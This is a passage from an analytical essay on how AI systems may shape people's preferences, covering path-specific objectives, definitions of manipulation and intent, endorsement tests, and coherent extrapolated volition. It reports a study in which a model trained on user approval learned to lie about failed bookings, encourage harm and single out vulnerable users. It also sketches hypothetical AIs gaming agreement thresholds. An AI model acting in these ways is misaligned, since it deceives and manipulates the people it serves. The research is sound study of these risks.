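With the usual objective, the AI picks X, because 80% is more than 60%. With the path-specific objective, it picks Y, because X gets only 50% once the AI receives no credit for shifting the user's tastes.

A budget for influence would count a change in a person's preferences against the AI, whereas a path-specific objective only withholds the reward for it. If the AI truthfully tells Ana that public life is mostly committee work, and she decides she wants that life, a path-specific objective neither rewards the AI for her change of mind nor penalizes it for telling her.

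Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the natural course. The most principled is to simulate how preferences would develop if the AI followed a trustworthy default policy. Designers could instead use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or assume that preferences stay as they are now. The estimate must not depend on the act the AI is considering, or the AI will again have an incentive to influence preferences. The estimate also has the usual problems of a baseline. For example, if advertising would have shifted the user's tastes anyway, so that X got 70%, the path-specific objective would pick X.

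Experiments alone can't measure these effects once they extend beyond a single step, because measuring them requires knowing what would happen if the AI's act changed the rest of the world but left preferences on their default course. A simulation can show this only if its assumptions about people are right.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path leads to a reward of 1 and a short one to a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its options as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it will take the short path.

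This flexibility is useful because the AI can serve Ana's new preferences if she changes her mind on her own. But the AI will also take advantage of changes it caused by accident. In a version where the agent acts at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushes the person into the river by mistake and then uses the short path. If the AI treats Ana's present preferences as given at each decision, a series of small accidents could leave her with preferences very different from those she started with.

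### Influence without an incentive

Removing an AI's incentive to change people's preferences makes people safe only if those preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already live with pressure from many directions. But they know of no way to prove that a system is stable, and a single ordinary behaviour with bad results would show that it isn't.

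Their own simulation was unstable. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in tastes but didn't stop it, and they didn't make the recommendations much less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because users saw the same topics more often.

The invented example shows the same problem if we add a third item, W, that gets 90% of clicks after shifting the user's tastes and 70% without the shift. W now scores highest under both objectives. The path-specific objective excludes the extra 20 points, but 70% still beats X and Y. The user's tastes therefore shift just as far as they would if the AI had been trying to shift them. Farquhar and colleagues give a realistic version, in which the posts a reader finds most interesting also happen to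 radicalise them.

Extrapolation may be even less stable than ordinary political opinion. In the earlier example with two arguments, a path-specific objective would give the AI no reason to prefer the order that led to preferences it could satisfy more easily. But the AI would still have to choose an order, and its choice would determine the result.

### Influence people want

The definition also covers some influence that people welcome. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without that incentive.

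Good teaching often changes preferences as well as beliefs and skills, so it can conflict with a ban on control incentives even if the ban applies only to preferences. Suppose lesson X leads a student to enjoy maths and practise more, which gives them an 80% chance of passing an exam. Without the new enjoyment, their chance would be 50%. Lesson Y is duller and gives them a 60% chance either way. These are the same numbers as in the two-item case, so if the student's enjoyment counts as delicate, a system with the path-specific objective picks the dull lesson.

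Designers could decide that enjoyment of maths is not delicate, so that the AI may encourage it. But they would then be choosing which preferences the AI may cultivate, and the approach was meant to spare them much of that choice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question. A diagram also does not show whether the student asked for the influence or would approve of it.

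### Intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues find four features in existing accounts of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each captures part of what seems wrong with Ann's campaign, but each is hard to define or measure.

| Feature | What it means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person improves the AI's reward in training | The AI may never learn to exploit the incentive |
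| Intent | One can understand the behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning towards an objective | Researchers disagree about how to detect this |
| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the AI is trying to change them | It is unclear how much they would have to know |
| Harm | The influence leaves the person worse off | The judgement depends on values and on a baseline |

An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance, though this is very unlikely, and a trained one might lack the data or ability to exploit an incentive it has. Looking only at the objective can also be misleading. For instance, a language model trained to imitate text may learn to write like the manipulative characters in novels.

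Intent helps separate a one-off accident from a systematic pattern. An AI that is still trying out random actions might do something covert, harmful and rewarding and not repeat it. Carroll and colleagues think a definition of manipulation that included this would be too broad. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) connects the distinction to the Act's concern with "purposefully" manipulative techniques.

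Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. This division seems too simple, because people often recognise a guilt trip and give in to it anyway. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation. Manipulation doesn't require lying either. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can just tell you about real recent crashes.

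A definition that requires harm would exclude influence that leaves people better off, but many people object to some of that influence too. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations because people tend to stick with the default. The result may be good, but it doesn't come from people thinking about organ donation. In Ana's case, it is hard even to say whether there is harm, because she would judge it by different standards in each of the two lives.

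### A formal test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without requiring an AI to have humanlike thoughts. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

Suppose a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys his neighbour's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knows that the fire will destroy it.

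Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough by itself. The full definition therefore uses a set of outcomes that would make another policy at least as good, and requires that no smaller set would have that effect. It also depends on what the agent believes about cause and effect, so an agent can't intend an outcome that it doesn't think it can influence.

By this test, Ann's AI intends to change her preferences when it follows the rule E(s(a)). If she were going to love car parks anyway, the AI could pave the field without the campaign and get the same score.

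The case of the two items is less straightforward because the verdict depends on which alternatives the comparison includes. When X and Y are the only options, the AI intends the clicks but not the shift in tastes, even though X wins only because of the shift. This is because Y would be as good as X if the clicks were guaranteed, but would still get only 60% of clicks if the shift were guaranteed. The result changes if the options also include a version of X that leaves tastes alone and gets 50%. If the shift were guaranteed, this version would get 80%, as X does, so the AI counts as intending the shift.

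Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if there is a path from its decision through the outcome to its utility, which a control incentive also requires. But a control incentive depends on what an optimal policy would gain from influencing something, whereas intention is about the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. A diagram can therefore contain both, or only the incentive, as with X and Y.

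Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, because an AI's beliefs are hard to inspect. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the AI changes what it does. They told the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said "banana", and it kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

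The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. More plausibly, the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to the subject or made it more cautious. A similar test of Ann's AI would have to make her love car parks without changing anything else the AI responds to, which would probably be difficult.

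An AI can also influence people heavily without intending to if its model of the world omits that influence. Some designers might even choose such a model to hide the incentive. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI may not divide a person into beliefs and preferences at all, so its plans might not look like plans to change either.

### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if their approval was its reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it for safety. Other language models played the users and gave the model's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the replies that users liked and away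 from those they disliked.

They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

- **Therapy-like conversations.** Users wanted to do something harmful and liked replies that encouraged them. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
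- **Advice.** Users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-like conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

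Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking task the model then discouraged users from booking instead of lying. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. Harmful behaviour also appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

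The study used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often such behaviour would occur in practice. Williams and colleagues argue that the result still matters if even a few real users give similar feedback, which seems plausible given the result when only 2% of simulated users did.

Most of the behavior the model learned also didn't work by changing preferences. In the therapy-like conversations, it satisfied harmful wishes that users already had, and in the booking task it created false beliefs. The advice task comes closest to changing preferences, because users who tried the harmful activity had a good experience and then rated the model's later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, and they didn't measure whether users came to want different things.

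### Persuading real people

More recent experiments with real people also measure something other than a change in preferences. This matters for extrapolated volition because extrapolation can correct false beliefs but may not undo a change in what someone cares about.

The evidence that AI can change attitudes is strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) pooled 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people and found that frontier models shifted political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. But a person's attitude to a policy depends on both what effects they expect it to have and which effects they think matter, so a change in either could explain the shift.

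Behaviour is no clearer as evidence of what people want. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a persuasive conversation made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But across models and types of conversation, the effect on signing was unrelated to the effect on support for the petition. Attitudes changed more in conversations where people said they had learned something, but signing didn't follow that pattern. An AI that treated every signature as evidence of what people wanted would therefore often be wrong about what had changed.

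The same caution applies to shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied 2,012 people who chose among five books. Between 22.4% and 61.2% of them picked a sponsored book, depending on the experimental condition, compared with 20% expected from random choice. The largest effect would matter to a bookseller, but someone can choose a recommended book without acquiring a new taste in reading.

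Covertness seems to account for much of AI's influence on beliefs. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that identified the model's manipulative tactics and possible hidden incentives, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than the beliefs of people without it. The interface also explained how the tactics worked and what harm they might do, so awareness of the influence may not explain the whole difference.

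*Talk2AI* (2026) notes that studies of AI persuasion often measure attitudes only immediately after a single conversation. Its dataset contains more than 30,000 conversational turns, with each participant discussing one topic with the same model over four weeks. Such data can help separate a passing reaction from a lasting change. However, participants discussed subjects such as climate change and health misinformation rather than what they wanted from life.

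*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on values, comes closer to studying preference change. It compared people who discussed a dilemma with a language model to people who used a non-interactive AI. Among the 200 American participants, conversation temporarily shifted priorities towards a "personal focus", which combines openness to change with self-enhancement. The shift may only reflect which values people had in mind at the time, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change in what they cared about.

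The researchers had told the model not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma, so its instructions gave it no goal that the shift would serve. Habits from its earlier training may still have caused the shift. If so, checking its instructions for an incentive or an intention would have missed the influence.

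## Influence judged by what the person would endorse

Knowing an AI's incentives and intentions doesn't tell us whether Ana minds its influence on her. A maths teacher sets out to change what a student enjoys, and the student may have enrolled for that reason. One could therefore allow an AI to change someone's preferences if the change fits that person's own meta-preferences. Nobody else then has to decide which preferences are good. Ana might welcome arguments about politics but refuse any attempt to change whom she loves, while her sister might feel the opposite.

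### Approving the result and approving the method

A person can approve of a new preference but not of how they got it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, therefore distinguish "meta-preferences" from "preference-change preferences". They use the first term only for preferences about what one's preferences are or will be, as when someone with racist instincts wishes to be rid of them. The second term covers preferences about how preferences form. For example, someone might wish they loved exercise but still object to an AI using subliminal messages to make them love it.

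Franklin and colleagues also distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. They don't define these exactly, but their discussion suggests that preference change is any change in what a person likes or dislikes, including automatic likings the person has never thought about. A change seems to be permissible if the person's preference-change preferences allow the method. It seems to be manipulation if the method bypasses the person's capacity for reflective choice, or leaves them unable to understand why they have the new preference. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character would be acceptable, but an addiction that somebody else induces would not.

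On this reading, some changes are neither permissible nor manipulative. Suppose Ana has asked the AI not to discuss politics with her, and it openly gives her sound political arguments anyway. She changes her mind after reflecting on them and knows exactly why, but the AI used a method she had refused.

Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have strong reason to prefer methods that aren't manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their goals. This is sensible advice, but it presupposes an idea of manipulation, so people's preferences about methods can't define it. Subliminal messages would presumably still manipulate a person who didn't mind them.

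According to a footnote, a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A man may love football more than almost anything but faintly wish he cared about it less. An AI that removed his love of football would satisfy his meta-preference but take away much of what he enjoys. Anyone applying an endorsement test therefore also has to decide how much weight each preference gets.

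### Learning what one wants and coming to want something else

Some changes in preference hardly seem to need the person's approval, such as those that come from being better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes these from "genuine" changes of value. For example, Ana may become better informed by discovering that she enjoys committee work, correcting a false belief about it, or thinking harder about what matters to her. An AI can then aim at the preferences she would have if she were better informed, which is what extrapolation is for.

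But people's values also drift, or adapt to whatever is available. Sometimes people change them on purpose, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it more. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so an AI can't justify the change by pointing to something the person has learned.

The distinction between revealing a preference and creating one is useful but hard to apply, because the same experience can do both. If Ana sits on a committee for a year and comes to love it, she may have discovered that she would always have liked it, or the year of practice may have made her like it. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour often comes before a preference and helps produce it.

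Adaptation is a particular problem for endorsement because a person's approval can adapt along with her wants. A woman who has lived for decades with few choices may want little and sincerely approve of wanting little. *Beyond Preferences* says the people affected would have to negotiate what counts as good assistance, rather than leaving such cases to the person's own meta-preferences. On its account, a good assistant lets values change through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection, choice and even drift, without manipulating or restricting them.

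### Before, after and along the way

Anyone who relies on endorsement has to say when the person gives it. Suppose Ana's taste for public life is now 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. She approves in advance of any change of up to 1 point and objects to anything larger, but afterwards she is glad of whatever changes made her who she is. The table shows three invented ways an AI could raise her taste for it to 9.

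| How Ana gets from 2 to 9 | Ana at 2, on the whole change | Ana at 9, on the whole change | Each Ana, on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A night of indoctrination | Objects | Approves | Objects |
| Seven monthly steps of 1 point | Objects | Approves | Approves |
| A conversation that gives her good reasons she had never considered | Objects | Approves | Objects |

The Ana at 2 stops the indoctrination and the slow drift, but she also stops the conversation. If she judges every change by how far it takes her from her present values, those values can never change much, even for reasons she would find excellent. One remedy is to ask her which ways of changing her values she accepts. She may say that she accepts whatever she concludes from an honest conversation, and the AI can then have one with her.

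Approving a method in advance doesn't always settle the matter, though. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions. In one example, a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who normally approves of reading learns that it would convert her too. She may reasonably treat the forecast as a reason to distrust this book, even though after reading it she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live.

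Asking the later self makes the test far too easy to pass. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap." If somebody can brainwash you into caring only about paperclips, they can probably also make you remember the brainwashing as a moment of insight. The Ana at 9 approves of all three routes, so her approval can't distinguish between them. Her regret would be more informative. An AI that tried to make her glad and failed would learn something from it, as would a teacher whose students all wished they had never come.

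Asking each Ana about the next step blocks the overnight indoctrination but lets the AI reach the same result in seven months. Armstrong's chain of ever more altruistic selves and Gandhi's pills work the same way. If every Ana could veto the whole change, the Ana at 2 would do so, and Ana's values would be frozen again. A cap of, say, 3 points from where she started would stop the drift at 5, but the AI would need a rule for choosing the starting point. If it reset that point every January, she could reach 5 in the first year, 8 in the second and 9 in the third.

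### Who approves of the approver

All these tests rely on Ana's meta-preferences, which an AI can also influence. Before running its campaign for car parks, her AI could spend a few weeks teaching her to enjoy campaigns and to think well of people who change their minds. She would then approve of the campaign. Designers could also require her to approve of changes to her meta-preferences, but that approval would come from preferences at a still higher level. An AI that gains from passing the test has a reason to influence whichever preferences the test relies on.

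Higher-level preferences don't seem any firmer, either. Franklin and colleagues note that people settle conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, their company and how someone presents the issue. People also seem to want their ethics to be consistent, which is a preference about meta-preferences. Hardly anyone has a considered view about which changes to their wish for consistency would be acceptable, so an AI might find that view easier to shape than a taste for car parks.

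One way to stop the regress is to fix the person's meta-preferences as they are on some date and use them from then on. The AI then gains nothing by changing them, just as it gains nothing under E(s) by changing ordinary preferences. Carlsmith has three objections to treating actual attitudes as final.

People may be conflicted about how to resolve their own internal conflicts. Asking them to use the best procedure is then like telling a group that is split over voting systems to settle the matter by voting with the best one. It is also unclear why people's preferences about their own preferences should override the others. If Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't, both are desires, and the second doesn't obviously have more authority just because it is about the first. Finally, if present attitudes pick the procedure, the person can't be wrong about the procedure. Carlsmith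 thinks people can reasonably reject a way of reflecting because it would make them give up something they cherish, but on this view nothing checks the attitudes behind that rejection.

The alternative is to use the meta-preferences the person would have after idealisation, but then we have to choose an idealisation. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and take no step unless another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step alone for a thousand years. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers. People stop deliberating because they run out of time, but that doesn't justify a stopping point in a definition of what is valuable. Wherever the process stops, the result could contain a mistake that one more check would have caught.

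### Why full information does not choose for us

Perhaps some procedure is best regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Carlsmith considers full information the most promising candidate. It works well for Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that the puppy is an unconscious robot made by aliens. Denny's case is harder. He knows that $10,000 would save several lives but is still inclined to spend it on a grand piano. He would give the money away if he imagined those lives more vividly. Since he already has the facts, someone has to decide that vivid imagination improves his judgment rather than just changing it.

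Franklin and colleagues regard the usual conditions for ideal preferences, such as rational reflection, full information, no pressure and plenty of time, as meta-preferences themselves. A person could instead think that their true preferences show in the more emotional parts of their life, and some research suggests that emotional decisions can be more consistent.

More information also doesn't resolve conflicts between values. Carlsmith reasons that if knowing some facts can't tell people what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them won't help. A being with full information would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that he can't explain to the original Joe. Original Joe would rather have happy puppies on the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible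 mistake, and original Joe has no neutral way to find out whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

Carlsmith assumes that people's values conflict, and that idealisation is supposed to produce definite values from them, so those definite values can't be used to test the idealisation. If people already had definite values stored in their heads, none of these problems would arise, because one could make people smarter and check that their values stayed the same. He concludes that an idealised self has authority over a person only if the person chooses to give it some.

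### Replies to the regress

Carlsmith allows that different procedures might still reach the same answer. He also allows for a more modest reply, that even if his idealised selves disagree about a great deal, almost none of them will want to eat as many bricks as possible. Eating bricks would then be a mistake for him under any reasonable idealisation. This seems right, and it gives an AI a short list of things to avoid. It helps less with Ana's choice between two decent lives, or with the altruist's novel.

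A commenter on the essay suggested taking small steps, with people at each stage approving the next one, and starting with the most obvious improvements, such as removing the risk of catastrophe while people think. The commenter expected the method to lose its value quickly after those, and admitted that even the simplest step involves a value judgement. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to such a process. But the AI also moved Ana from 2 to 9 in small steps, so the method's safety depends on who proposes them.

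Carlsmith's own answer is that people have to create some of their values by choosing them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend can refuse to follow that self, and can treat what he would become under certain conditions as one more fact to respond to. Carlsmith still likes to imagine an idealised civilisation of his own ghosts, who can explore any possible life and report back, but he treats them as advisers. The further they go beyond what he can understand, the more he has to decide for himself whether to trust them.

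This is a good answer for a person thinking about their own life, because a choice that creates a value doesn't have to match anything and so needs no final check. Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked out how such choices differ from arbitrary ones. For an AI, the answer brings back an old problem, because the choice now belongs to the actual Ana, in her actual circumstances, and the AI can influence her more easily than any other version of her. Someone still has to define what would count as the AI making the choice for her.

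*On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, a short post by a forum user who also wants to keep this choice, proposes that the AI supply accurate data and valid inferences, and that only the user may update the user's values. When the two discuss values, each should be about equally likely to change their mind, so that persuasion isn't one-sided. This symmetry could be measured, which isn't true of most endorsement tests. But the AI might satisfy it by changing its own mind on ten trivial questions and the user's on ten important ones. It could also choose which accurate data to supply, and a superintelligence would know how each item was likely to affect Ana. The post also allows that an AI might justifiably manipulate people with extremely dangerous values, and someone else would have to decide who those people were.

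### The man who does not want to know

Extrapolation begins by adding knowledge, which most people would probably endorse. *Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition*, a LessWrong post, is about someone who wouldn't, because he is proud of his ignorance and opposes the spread of certain knowledge, even to himself. If ignorance is a core part of who he is, not much of him may be left in an AI's extrapolation of what he would be like if he knew the facts.

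It matters who learns a fact that a person would rather not know. Suppose a man doesn't want to know whether he carries a gene for an incurable disease. The AI can use the answer without telling him, and the post's author pointed out in the comments that CEV doesn't require it to tell him. An informed version of him might even advise silence, because he would remember how much he had wanted not to know. Including the fact in the extrapolation therefore overrides very little of what he wants. The AI only has to avoid revealing the answer through its behaviour, for example by suddenly no longer discussing his pension.

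An obscurantist who wants to *act* as if he didn't know is a harder case. One commenter imagines a woman with cancer who believes that nobody can ever establish whether homoeopathy works. Conventional treatment would give her a 10% chance of survival and homoeopathy 0.1%. She reasons that any figure other than 50% would be a claim to know, so she chooses homoeopathy. If this is just bad reasoning, extrapolation corrects it and she chooses the conventional treatment. But people have died for their beliefs before, and she may want to decide as though the chance were 50%, whatever the true figure, more than she wants to live. Using the true figures to choose her treatment would then override her wishes, even if nobody told her what they were.

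Yudkowsky's formula for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) seems to protect the obscurantist, because it includes the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Another commenter argued that a CEV against the obscurantist's desires is a contradiction in terms, and that a person who doesn't want his desires to change at all has no personal CEV. The post's author replied that "knew more" requires the fact that the later clauses exclude, so the formula might contradict itself in such a case, in which case it would produce no result for that person.

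The result depends on which clause the AI applies first. If it starts with the obscurantist's present wishes about extrapolation, it never adds the fact. If it adds the fact first and then asks how he wants to be extrapolated, the informed man may well be glad to know, but a later self's approval is easy to get. Yudkowsky's 2004 way around the circularity adds knowledge first, so the Fred who chooses the definition of wisdom already knows more. If an obscurantist objects to adding knowledge, this order overrides him before the AI consults him.

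That may still be the right order. A man who avoids a fact out of fear might be grateful to anyone who got him to face it, and an AI that never adds unwelcome facts would leave many people's mistakes uncorrected. But this justification comes from the designers, who think that knowing more makes a person a better judge, and not from the man's own meta-preferences.

### Limits that hold whatever people want

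If designers have to make some value judgements anyway, they could make a few openly and not let anyone's wishes override them. *Position* proposes this for its minimum standards of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. It observes that extrapolation already relies on accuracy and competence, because "knew more" and "thought faster" make no sense without them. In the obscurantist's case, the proposal therefore makes explicit a commitment that CEV already makes implicitly.

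Honesty is a separate case because an AI following CEV might conclude that idealised people would endorse some well-meant lies. An exaggerated account of a treatment can make patients stick to it, and false encouragement can get someone through marathon training. An AI that only maximises good outcomes would discover such lies and use them. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan) therefore makes honesty a constraint, so that the AI never weighs a lie against the good it might do. If no useful answer is both honest and lawful, the AI can decline to answer.

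A fixed rule like this ends the regress for lying. The AI gains nothing by teaching Ana to welcome comforting lies, because the rule doesn't depend on her preferences at any level. But the people who wrote the rule have now made the value judgement for her, by deciding that she won't get a comforting lie even if she sincerely wants one now and then.

Kazeev and Phan defend the choice of standards by arguing that each can be checked against something other than people's preferences: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the AI itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably. This explains how to check whether an AI meets the standards, but not why they should outrank what people want. One can also check objectively whether an AI obeys its manufacturer, but few people would make that an absolute limit. Kazeev and Phan also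 argue that almost any set of goals needs these standards to succeed, though they concede that this doesn't guarantee that idealised people would want honesty or lawfulness. They acknowledge that choosing such measures belongs to a particular tradition, and reply that AI developers have largely made the choice already.

The limits are less fixed in practice than in principle. Kazeev and Phan expect users to abandon an assistant that lectures them for requesting a sales pitch. They would settle for a standard somewhat above that of the surrounding society and tighten it as institutions allow. Under this standard, the AI writes the pitch but doesn't invent a customer's testimonial. How strict the rule can be then depends partly on what people will tolerate, and AI systems may change that over the years.

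An AI that is banned from deceiving people can also still influence them in many ways. *Position* compares its remaining freedom to that of an honest clinician, who may choose the framing, emphasis and order of information. In the earlier example with two arguments, the order alone decided the result, and neither argument had to be false. The altruist's novel contains no lies either. The proposed definition of honesty forbids strategically incomplete answers meant to win approval, so it would stop an AI from hiding one of the two arguments to please its user. But it wouldn't obviously stop the AI from presenting both in the order that suited it. Designers could add a rule about the order, but they would then be deciding which way the person's mind changes.

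## Collective extrapolation and each person's say

Many of the difficulties in extrapolating Ana would exist even if she were the only person on Earth. An AI that extrapolates all of humanity also has to account for people changing one another, and its designers have to decide how much say each person gets.

### Extrapolating people alone or together

Yudkowsky's clause "had grown up farther together" requires the AI to model how extrapolated people would teach, persuade and provoke one another, rather than extrapolate each person alone and merge the results afterwards. Yudkowsky wanted this partly for realism, since people live among others, and partly because he thought social forces help make people nicer. The procedure could leave out social influences that people judged not worth extrapolating. For example, the AI wouldn't have to search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

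Joint extrapolation can produce agreement that would not exist otherwise. Suppose three neighbours are deciding how much of their valley to leave wild, on a scale from 0 to 10. Extrapolated separately, they would settle on 0, 3 and 9. If the AI extrapolates them together and assumes that each gives equal weight to all three views, they agree on 4. If it assumes that the third neighbour never changes her view and the other two repeatedly move halfway towards it, they all approach 9.

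An AI that acts only on agreement would do nothing after extrapolating the neighbours separately. After extrapolating them together, it would find complete agreement and act, but an assumption about who listens to whom would determine whether it acted on 4 or 9. Yudkowsky admitted that social interaction is probably too complex to predict exactly, and he relied on the AI to measure how uncertain its predictions were. The AI would detect the gap between 4 and 9 only if it tried both assumptions.

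Separate extrapolation doesn't avoid such choices. Yudkowsky gives the example of a six-month-old baby. The idea that babies should become adult humans exists in their genes and their parents, but probably not in their minds. A baby extrapolated alone might therefore never want to become an adult human, and an AI that followed the baby's wishes could turn it into a strange kind of super-infant. He thought most extrapolated people would want to prevent this, though he acknowledged that a later civilisation might ask what was wrong with it.

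He also rejected the more radical idea of having the AI extrapolate and serve each person separately, without merging their wishes. A collective procedure can replace itself with an individual one if people want that. But people served separately have no joint way to rewrite the rules for how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever.

### When agreement pays

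In Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, a wish counts for more when more people actively share it, feel strongly about it and have thought it through. Active disagreement counts against the wish, but muddled disagreement counts against it less. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, and under this weighting a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

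An AI that acts only when people agree may have a reason to create agreement. Suppose five people share an island, and the AI may act on a wish only if four of them agree. Two want a bridge to the mainland and three don't. Under E(s), the AI has to wait. But if it may count preferences it has altered, as under E(s(a)), it can persuade two more people and then build a bridge that most of the islanders originally opposed. It would probably pick the two who were easiest to persuade. It might even choose a different wish, since it would do best with whichever was easiest to spread and grant.

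Requiring all five to agree would protect the last opponent from being outvoted, but it would also give the AI a reason to convert her. With a lower threshold, the AI would need to convert fewer people but could override more of them.

The AI might not have to convert any opponents. Suppose each islander's wish has a strength of 5, so support for the bridge is 10 and opposition is 15. If the AI confuses the three opponents until their wishes count for only a fifth as much, opposition falls to 3. Yudkowsky gave no formula for this discount, and he wanted it to be easier to counter agreement than to create it. But any rule that discounts muddled opposition gives an AI some reason to muddle its opponents if it is allowed to count preferences it has altered.

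The 2004 proposal does not reward the AI for finding more agreement, and it tells the AI to keep options open where people's future course is unclear. The AI has a motive to create agreement when its score rises with the number of agreed wishes it satisfies and it is allowed to count preferences it has changed. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that extrapolation need not produce complete agreement among humans, but the AI on the island doesn't need complete agreement to have this motive.

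### Shaping people before the extrapolation begins

If the AI always uses people's preferences as they were on a fixed date, it gains nothing by changing them afterwards, but other people can still change them before that date. The two islanders who want a bridge could spend the preceding year campaigning for it. Lying about the cost wouldn't help them, because extrapolation would correct the false beliefs. But they could raise their neighbours' children to love bridges, or drive an opponent off the island before the AI counts anyone.

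One of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV in 2004 was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial procedure. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build such an AI and cautious enough to fear getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jewish programmer who was building one. That programmer would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice that each side could give the other. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world, since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims.

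Yudkowsky answers Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, in a similar way. Anyone may advise Yudkowsky on what the AI should do, but he deletes the adviser's own name from the advice. Dennis then has nothing to recommend unless he can state a general principle.

These are good reasons not to fight over whom the AI consults, but people would still have a reason to change those it will consult. In Yudkowsky's story, the terrorists still worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they want the AI to extrapolate everyone far enough to recognize the truth of Islam. If they doubted that extrapolation would do this, they could try to convert people first. Dennis could also spend years making people admire him, and then recommend that the AI do whatever people want.

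Extrapolation weakens this motive to the extent that it undoes the conversions. Yudkowsky proposed basing the procedure on the people alive today, which also leaves less to gain from raising a large new generation of supporters. He wrote that he didn't know whether careful builders would have anything left to fight over. LessWrong commenters have defended an equal vote for everyone as the most natural point on which rivals could agree. They have also warned that if people had to bargain over CEV, heads of state and employees of AI companies would probably end up with far more than an equal share.

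### A parliament of extrapolated people

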